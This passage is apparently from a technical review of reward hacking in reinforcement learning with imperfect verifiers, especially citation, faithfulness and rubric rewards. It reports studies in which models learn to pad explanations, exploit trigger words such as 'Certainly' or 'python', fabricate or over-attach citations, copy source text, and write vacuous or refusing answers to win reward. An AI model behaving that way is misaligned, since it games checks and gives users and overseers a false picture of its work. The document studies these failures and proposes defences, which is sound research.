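Suppose a system can find support for 60% of the claims it could make. For the other 40%, it can find only pages that are on topic but don't support the claim. The judge accepts 95% of the supporting citations and 50% of the others, and each accepted citation earns 1 point.

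| What the system does with unsupported claims | From supported claims | From unsupported claims | Reward per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Cites any on-topic page | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.77 |

Citing on-topic pages raises the reward by 35%, although 40% of the resulting citations are bad. A stricter judge would shrink this gain, but as long as the judge accepts some bad citations, citing something earns a higher reward than citing nothing.

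### A penalty for rejected citations

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty *L* for each rejected citation. If *a* is the false acceptance rate, a bad citation earns 1 point with probability *a* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *a*, so on average it earns

*a* − (1 − *a*) *L*

The expected reward from a bad citation is zero when *L* = *a* / (1 − *a*). When *L* is smaller, a bad citation still has a positive expected reward, and when *L* is larger, the system does better to drop the claim.

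| False acceptance rate *a* | Break-even penalty *L* |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 |

These false acceptance rates are realistic for hard cases, since Verma's models accepted about 40 to 60% of wrong pages from court opinions. The break-even penalty rises quickly with the rate, reaching 9 at a rate of 0.9.

A large penalty can deter good citations too. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of them, a good citation raises the expected reward only while *L* is below (1 − *r*) / *r*. That limit is 19 when *r* is 5%. But if some claims need an inference that the judge misses 40% of the time, the limit for those claims is 1.5, the same as the break-even penalty for bad citations at *a* = 0.6. No penalty would then discourage the bad citations without also discouraging the good ones. In general, a workable penalty exists only if *a* + *r* is less than 1.

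The false acceptance rate also depends on which pages the system picks. Suppose a developer measures *a* = 0.5 and sets *L* at 1.2 to be safe. If the system finds a kind of page that the judge wrongly accepts 70% of the time, each bad citation to such a page earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.34 on average. The developer has to set the penalty for the highest false acceptance rate the system can reach, which may be well above the average on a benchmark.

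A developer could instead reward the share of citations that pass. Dropping the unsupported claims would then score 0.95, and citing on-topic pages for them would score 0.77, so the incentive to cite those pages disappears. But a single well-supported sentence would score as highly as a full report, and any bonus for broader coverage could bring the incentive back.

### Group-relative training

Many of the training runs that test such effects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it as follows:

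1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each answer *i* a reward *rᵢ*.
3. A program computes each answer's advantage, *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

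Suppose two of four long reports drop their unsupported claims and earn 0.57 per claim, while the other two cite on-topic pages and earn 0.77. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the second pair earned only 0.59, the advantages would be practically the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. A small gain in reward from bad citations can therefore have a large effect if the answers are otherwise similar. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

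### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that every bad answer has the same chance *a* of passing and every good one the same chance *r* of failing. A bad answer that passes by luck gets a positive advantage, but similar answers fail at other times, and on average the good ones still score higher. The gap between the two averages is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *r*

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. For the judge in the worked example, it is 0.45. Rad and colleagues derive how the probability *p* of a bad answer changes over time under GRPO:

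*dp/dt* = −η (*J* / σ) *p*² (1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so bad answers disappear over training if *J* is above 0 and become dominant if it is below 0. In this model, as long as *J* is above 0, noise affects only the speed of learning. At *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

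The choice between a bad citation and no citation is an exception. Dropping an unsupported claim is the right decision but never earns a point, while a bad citation earns a point half the time. For that choice, *J* is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so even perfectly random errors would teach the system to cite pages that don't support its claims. A penalty above the break-even point makes *J* positive.

Errors that favour a particular behaviour are a further problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce the keyword, and the verifier then errs much more often than it did at the start. More attempts don't average these errors out, because the errors all reward the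 same behaviour.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on sums with decimals, where a program can compute every correct answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. With a perfect verifier, final accuracy was 85.6%. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but mostly kept doing the sums properly, and final accuracy was 64.3%. In another, the trigger was "python", and the model began writing imitation Python code followed by an invented output. Final accuracy in that run was 0.6%.

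The initial error rate poorly predicted how much a verifier harmed learning. A verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, stalled learning. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed but gave worse results. A verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese.

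Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the keywords by the quality of the answers containing them, measured as the average true advantage of all answers with the trigger. If the trigger is common and the average is negative, training tends to collapse, and if the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off too low. On-topic citations would probably fall in the milder case, since an on-topic page is more likely to support a claim than an off-topic one. That is an extrapolation from arithmetic, though, and it ignores the option of citing nothing.

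### Access policies with known reasons

Nobody can compute the true support for every citation to a web page. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the equivalent. Its access policies are ordered lists of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the target domain and the number of past violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations of these features, few enough for a program to check them all.

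The model sees a request, the policy and the decision, and writes a short explanation that cites some of the features. A set of features is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever values the other features took. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The true score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, combines two measures:

- *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set.
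- *Recall* (*R*) is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites, taking whichever set it covers best.

The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this exact verifier in seven ways. The "sufficiency" verifier, for example, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features doesn't lower the score. The outcome-only verifier ignores the reasons and checks whether the explanation states the right decision.

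Before training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5. Selection error suits group-relative training better than average error size does, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages.

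They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact verifier scored every attempt without affecting the training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests from policies kept out of training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
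| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% of features misread at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread at random | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% of features misread at random | 0.351 | 0.641 |

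With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the verifier's score on the held-out requests reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation described the policy blocking an intern who wasn't logged in, had two past violations, and wanted to email personal data and credentials to a public domain. Only three of the eight features it cited mattered, so its precision was 3/8. Its recall was 1, which made its true score 0.55, but the verifier gave it 1.00. The explanations became slightly shorter as they cited more features, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

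The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks, because they all stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, every explanation in the group received the same reward, so the model learned nothing. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score.

Training against the LLM judge did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865 compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact verifier. But the judge, Claude Haiku, only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program decided whether those features mattered. The result is therefore weak evidence about a judge that has to decide whether a page supports a claim, and it comes from a single run.

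Misreading each feature at random 15% of the time did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier. With ten features, that error rate affects about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰), so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that random errors are mild.

### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training program for different hardware and repeated the comparison, with some variations in the model and settings. The sufficiency verifier still led to padding, but it lowered the true score much less. In the original runs, the true score ended 0.218 below that of models trained on the exact reward. In ten new runs, it ended between 0.017 and 0.096 below, and in three of these the difference was within two standard errors of zero. They tested several explanations for why the shortfall was smaller, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical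 precision, but none accounted for it.

The loss from random misreading shrank even more. At 15%, it was 0.018 and 0.012 in two new runs, compared with 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier in runs with matching settings. With the outcome-only verifier, the loss was 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in the other, so a model that gets almost no signal can evidently still drift.

Arunkumar and colleagues had also fitted a formula to the original results:

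*damage* ≈ β × *selection error* × *share of steps in which the model learned something*

β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high and 0.77 for those that score them too low. The new runs gave 0.57 and 0.18. Overgenerous verifiers still did more damage for the same selection error, but the formula can't predict how much damage a given verifier will do. Nor could they confirm the effect by training on 14 real public policies. Those were so easy that even the run with the exact reward had nothing to learn from in 85 of the 150 steps.

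### Policy features and cited texts

A padded explanation resembles an answer with too many citations. All ten features describe the request, so an irrelevant one is still on topic, much like the passage about repainting the Calder Bridge. The sufficiency verifier also resembles ALCE's citation recall, which measures whether the cited passages together support the sentence. A system rewarded on that measure alone could attach every passage it had found. ALCE's separate precision score is meant to prevent this.

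The resemblance is weaker for claims without any support, because the padded explanations usually still contained the real reasons, whereas the system in the worked example cites a page that contains none. Features are also simpler than texts. They can't be misquoted, come from an unreliable source or contradict the claim, and adding one never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Padding therefore always works against the sufficiency verifier, while an on-topic page passes a real judge only some of the time. The simulation shows that a small model can discover and exploit this kind of gap within 150 steps, but its numbers don't apply to citations.

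### Whether noisy verifiers are tolerable

The theory of random errors has experimental support. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)*A*, which has the same sign as *A* when *p* is below one half. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors, although the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from Lv and colleagues, whose model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips.

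*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports much less encouraging results than some earlier work, which had suggested that models could learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked one of these sets of "wrong" answers and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers were correct. Training on the rest gave a score 9 points lower than training on correct answers, about the same as rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. They also checked 600 database questions with human-written training answers, corrected 372 of them, and found that training on the original set gave results 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected one.

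The two sides mostly studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments don't cover a verifier's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that a language model had produced, so training rewarded errors the model was already inclined to make. When Plesner and colleagues used language models to predict test results instead of running the tests, the outcome depended heavily on the judge. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the real score fell. They did only one run with each judge.

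A verifier's persistent blind spot doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi also review a study by Chuyifei Zhang in which incomplete program tests accepted wrong code. These tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies they cover used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical. Still, a judge that accepts on-topic pages seems to make the harmful kind of error, because research agents already produce such citations in large numbers.

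*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports an extreme case. The model had to replace a string of digits according to a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The task made cheating unusually easy, and the model had seen examples of it before reinforcement learning.

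Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every answer, reward and model parameter, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. In the worked example, 77% of the claims have an accepted citation. The figure would be the same if 81% of the claims had real support and the judge accepted 95% of good citations and no bad ones (0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77).

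Checking correctness separately can break the tie. In a second version of the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the wrong ones less likely. The model then answered 95.2% correctly, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

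## Training models on citation and faithfulness rewards

In most of the training experiments so far, a program could compute the correct answer. A reward for citing sources usually has no such answer to compare with, so what it rewards depends on the check the developers choose. That check can be a human rating of a quotation, a judge's verdict on a source, a search for the answer string, or the share of sentences that a checker accepts.

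### Human ratings of quoted evidence

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. A program restricts the quotation to exact text from the page, so GopherCite can't make one up. This doesn't guarantee that the quotation supports the answer, so the researchers relied on people to judge that.

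Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation. They marked an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, so their judgments of support depended partly on whether the answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred.

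One answer in the paper is supported but not plausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that do. It quoted a page with almost the same sentence, but the reply doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

A smaller model learned from 33,242 of these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score served as the reward in reinforcement learning, and was also used to select the highest-scoring of many answers GopherCite wrote. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

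| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on well-rated examples, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Trained on well-rated examples, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points on both sets. The sets have only 115 and 121 questions, too few to establish which of the two filtered versions is better.

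Menick and colleagues also used a program to pair each correct answer from Natural Questions with the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. Raters accepted 51.3% of these pairs, compared with 83.5% when the same answers were paired with the paragraph that a human annotator had marked, so the difference comes from the evidence.

GopherCite's answers could be supported without being true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that few pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source can hardly give the true answer.

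The GopherCite paper also notes that a quotation can be cherry-picked or come from an unreliable page, and that some true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, have no short passage to quote. The training also doesn't ensure that GopherCite relied on the passage it quotes.

### Rewards that never check the source

GopherCite's raters could see the quotation. But an evaluator who sees only a list of references may prefer a longer list, even if some of the references don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that models had learned to exploit this preference during training. Naboulsi asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine.

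The models' rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

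Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Models that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations on request, real or not. Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, and wrongly predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent with a reward that does check sources. Most of the reward comes from rubrics, and a smaller part comes from citations. For each claim *c* in the agent's answer, a judge (GPT-4.1-mini) reads the text of all the sources cited for it, joined together, and gives two scores:

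- *Recall*, *r*(*c*), is 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Precision*, *p*(*c*), is 1 if the text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.

A formula combines the two into an F1 score for the claim, which is 0 if both are 0:

*f*(*c*) = 2 *r*(*c*) *p*(*c*) / (*r*(*c*) + *p*(*c*))

The reward for the whole answer is

*citation reward* = 0.6 × (average of *f* over all claims) + 0.4 × *format*

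where *format* is the share of the answer's citations that point to a passage the agent actually retrieved. For an answer with one claim and one valid citation, the rewards are:

| The cited source | Recall | Precision | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Supports part of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Is only on topic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Is off topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

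An on-topic source therefore earns no more than an off-topic one, and both get 0.4 just for being present. They score the same because of the order of averaging. For an answer with one supported claim and one claim whose source is only on topic, Shao and colleagues average the two claims' F1 scores, which gives 0.5. If they had averaged recall and precision first, the averages would have been 0.5 and 1, for an F1 of 0.67, and the second source would have earned something for being on topic.

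A claim that needs a citation but has none also gets an F1 of 0. With a perfect judge, an agent that already has a valid citation elsewhere in its answer gains nothing by attaching an on-topic page to an unsupported claim, and would earn a higher reward by dropping the claim. With a lenient judge, attaching the page can raise the reward. In the TREC study, GPT-4o rated 44% of the passages that assessors had marked "No Support" as partial support and 17% as full support. At those rates, an on-topic source would have an average F1 of 0.46, and the reward in the table would rise from 0.4 to 0.68. This is only an illustration, because DR Tulu uses a different model as its judge and the TREC assessors were sometimes wrong.

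The precision score also does little to discourage unnecessary citations. The judge evaluates the sources together, so adding an unnecessary passage to a good one doesn't lower the score as long as the combined text still seems relevant. ALCE would give the unnecessary passage a precision of 0.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights its citation reward in the same way and includes the judge's prompt. The prompt's definition of full support describes the statement and the source as "almost identical." A judge that took this literally might mark down the claim that the Calder Bridge opened in 1931 when the source gives the date as three years after 1928, and an agent could avoid the lower score by copying the source's wording. The definition of partial support allows a small part of the statement to contradict the source, so the passage with the 1934 opening might earn partial credit.

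### DR Tulu's citations after training

On a set of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The judge for this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't used in training, so the gains don't just reflect learning to score well with GPT-4.1-mini.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues turned the reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had levelled off and was slowing the run. They turned it back on for the last 650 steps because the citations had got worse. In a separate comparison, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward, and the overall scores on the scientific questions were almost equal (86.4 with it and 86.7 without).

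That overall score averages the two citation measures with two measures of content, so a change in the citations could be hard to see in it. Both runs had also already completed 650 steps with the citation reward. The later decline suggests that the reward matters over a longer period, but measuring how much would require a run without it from the start.

One of the evaluation prompts in *DR Tulu* also contains the confusion between topic and support. Under that prompt, if only a source's title is available, the judge should count the source as supporting the claim when the title suggests that it is "likely relevant".

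### String matching in VERITAS

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS, a method that adds rewards for intermediate steps to the training of Search-R1, an agent previously rewarded only for its answers. The main part of the reward is still 1 point for an exactly correct answer. One added reward, weighted 0.05, is for reasoning that properly uses the text the agent has just retrieved, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Claude's verdicts. The other, weighted 0.02, is for a final answer that follows from the agent's last block of reasoning.

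To check this last link, a program looks for the answer string in the reasoning, so if the answer is "1931", reasoning that concludes "the bridge did not open in 1931" would pass. Zhou and colleagues accepted this test of mention because an entailment model they had also tried often rejected sound reasoning when the answer was just a name or a date.

The table gives average percentages over seven question sets.

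| Reward | Exactly correct answers | Reasoning uses the retrieved text | Answer string is in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Plus use of retrieved text | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Plus string match | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Plus both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Training on the string-match reward improved the string-match score no more than training on the other reward did. The gain in the use of retrieved text is larger, but the same model gave the reward and measured the gain, so part of it may come from reasoning that suits that model.

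Zhou and colleagues report reward hacking when they rewarded the use of retrieved text from the start of training, instead of phasing the reward in after the first pass through the data. Measured use of retrieved text rose to 76.6%, while correct answers fell to 43.3%, compared with the phased reward. But Search-R1 did no better, at 43.1%. The same figures could come from an agent that became more faithful but not more accurate, so they are weak evidence of hacking.

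### Copying as a way to earn a support reward

The evidence is much stronger in Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They studied a common reward for long answers based on retrieved passages, the share of sentences that the passages support:

*R* = (number of supported sentences) / (number of sentences)

The checker, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, counts a sentence as supported if it estimates the probability of support at 50% or more. Pham and colleagues call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and "authored" otherwise. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this reward and tested it on ASQA, with and without two common safeguards. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

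| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Answers found (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

When trained on the reward alone, the model earned nearly the maximum score by writing very short answers made mostly of copied text. In 81% of the answers, it wrote no sentence of its own. Exact match, the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the response, fell by almost 18 points.

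Pham and colleagues explain the incentive by splitting the reward into two parts. Let *ρ* be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, *s_c* the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and *s_a* the share of authored sentences that it accepts. Then

*R* = *s_a* + *ρ* (*s_c* − *s_a*)

Before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences Qwen copied on ASQA and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At those rates, going from no copying to full copying would raise the average score from 84.7 to 95.8 without making the model any better at writing supported sentences. Each additional ten percentage points of copying adds only 1.1 points, but GRPO scores answers relative to one another, so a small, consistent advantage is enough to reinforce copying. But copying alone can't explain a reward of 98.9. The model must also have produced sentences, whether copied or not, that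 the checker was more likely to accept than its usual ones.

Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose differently. After training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8% with an exact match of 0.5%, and only 4.6% of the words were copied. Pham and colleagues call such sentences "vacuous", meaning the checker would accept them based on the question alone.

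### A correct checker and a poor target

In the legal and TREC studies, the judges passed citations that should have failed. Here the checker is mostly right, because a sentence copied from a passage is normally supported by that passage. "A film was made" is also supported if the passages are about a film. The reward is a poor target because it gives these sentences the same score as a supported sentence that answers the question in the model's own words.

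A better checker would not solve the problem, because copied sentences do contain fewer errors. People labelled 131,087 sentences and found errors in 1.9% of the copied ones and 12.2% of the authored ones. A checker that reproduced these labels perfectly would still accept about ten percentage points more of the copied sentences. Word overlap may widen the gap for an automatic checker, but the human labels show that most of it comes from a real difference in error rates.

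Earlier work showed that copying from sources can raise citation scores. Answers copied from the top search result scored nearly perfectly on ALCE, and Bing Chat's accurate citations in 2023 came partly from copying. In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues mention copying retrieved text word for word as a way to raise citation precision, and suggest adding rubric items that penalise it.

### Why the penalties moved the problem

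The first safeguard in the table is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from the original model's. It held copying at about the original level, but refusals more than doubled, answers became shorter, and more sentences were vacuous. The penalty limits how far the model can change to earn reward, but it doesn't change which answers are rewarded. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only shrink the gain in reward along with the shortcuts.

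The second safeguard subtracts a penalty proportional to the share of copied words. The penalty was set at the difference in acceptance rates between copied and authored sentences, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, since the average reward was still 92.0. A refusal needs few copied words and makes no risky claims, so it scores well under this reward.

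GRPO adds to the difficulty by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues examined answers sampled before training. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous authored ones more likely, so it barely distinguishes between the two kinds.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

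Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied from the passages.
2. The checker would not accept it on the basis of the question alone.
3. The checker gives a probability *p* above 0.5 that the passages support it.

A sentence that passes gets a credit of 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, which rises from 0 at *p* = 0.5 to 1 at *p* = 1. All other sentences get 0. The program then compares each sentence's credit with those of all sentences in all answers to the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer.

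Suppose the question is who designed the Calder Bridge and when it opened, and the model has the passage about the city choosing Moreau's design in 1928. The table shows three sentences the model might write. For this example, the checker gives each one a 95% probability of being supported, and these are the only sentences in the group.

| Sentence | Supported? | ASC credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
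| The city chose Ines Moreau's design for the Calder Bridge in 1928. | Yes | 0 (copied) | −0.71 |
| The Calder Bridge had a designer, and it opened. | Yes | 0 (vacuous) | −0.71 |
| Moreau's bridge opened to traffic in 1931. | Yes | 0.93 | +1.41 |

The original reward would give full marks to an answer containing any of these sentences. ASC makes only the third more likely.

Pham and colleagues trained four models with ASC, with between three and nine billion parameters, and tested each on five question sets. Three of the sets played no part in the training. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B:

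| Training | Authored sentences that are unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Support reward with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Support reward for each sentence | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

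Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. On each of the four models, at least one other method had a lower average error rate, but those methods produced fewer supported authored sentences, and a model can lower its error rate just by writing less.

The tests are also necessary. When trained without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA doubled.

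These results come from language models that took no part in the training, but human annotators found a smaller improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, the error rate fell by more than a third according to the automatic judge, from 27.9 to 17.4%, and by a quarter according to the annotators, from 33.2 to 24.8%. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, people preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two LLM judges rated the two sets of answers about equally good overall.

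ASC has its own gaps. The copy test only matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Even so, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC also gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases the automatic judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. Because the checker compares each sentence with all the retrieved passages, the reward also doesn't depend on whether the model cites the right one.

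## Training models on rubric judges

A rubric judge decides whether a model's answer meets a criterion, much as a citation verifier decides whether a cited text supports a claim. A judge that confuses topical mention with support will therefore credit an answer that merely mentions the criterion's subject.

Suppose a user who takes lithium asks about painkillers, and one criterion is *States that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood*. A model answers, "If you take lithium, ask your doctor before using painkillers such as ibuprofen, and keep having your regular blood tests." This advice is sensible and mentions ibuprofen, lithium and blood, but it doesn't meet the criterion because it never states that ibuprofen can raise the lithium level. If the judge passes it anyway, training will teach the model that mentioning ibuprofen is enough.

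### The reward and the two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training rewards such mistakes. Let *w_k* be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g_k* be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. Positive weights are for things an answer should have, and negative weights for things it should avoid. The reward is

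*R* = [sum of *w_k g_k* over positive weights + sum of |*w_k*| (1 − *g_k*) over negative weights] / sum of all |*w_k*|

All the weights in their training data are positive, so *R* is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. If the ibuprofen criterion has a weight of 5 and the only two other criteria have weights of 3 and 2, an answer that meets only those two should get a reward of 0.5. If the judge wrongly marks the ibuprofen criterion as met too, the reward doubles to 1.

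They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge. They had picked the two judges by comparing candidates with the majority vote of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on the untrained model's answers. The figures are percentages of all criteria:

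| Judge | Field | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The false acceptance rates are higher because they count only criteria that should fail. The panel gave the untrained model about 25% of the available credit in medicine and 30% in science. If about 70 to 75% of the criteria should fail, the weak judge's false acceptance rate was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science, and the strong judge's was 6 to 8%.

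### Wrong credits during training

The panel had no influence on the training. It graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts per field at checkpoints 25 steps apart. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated

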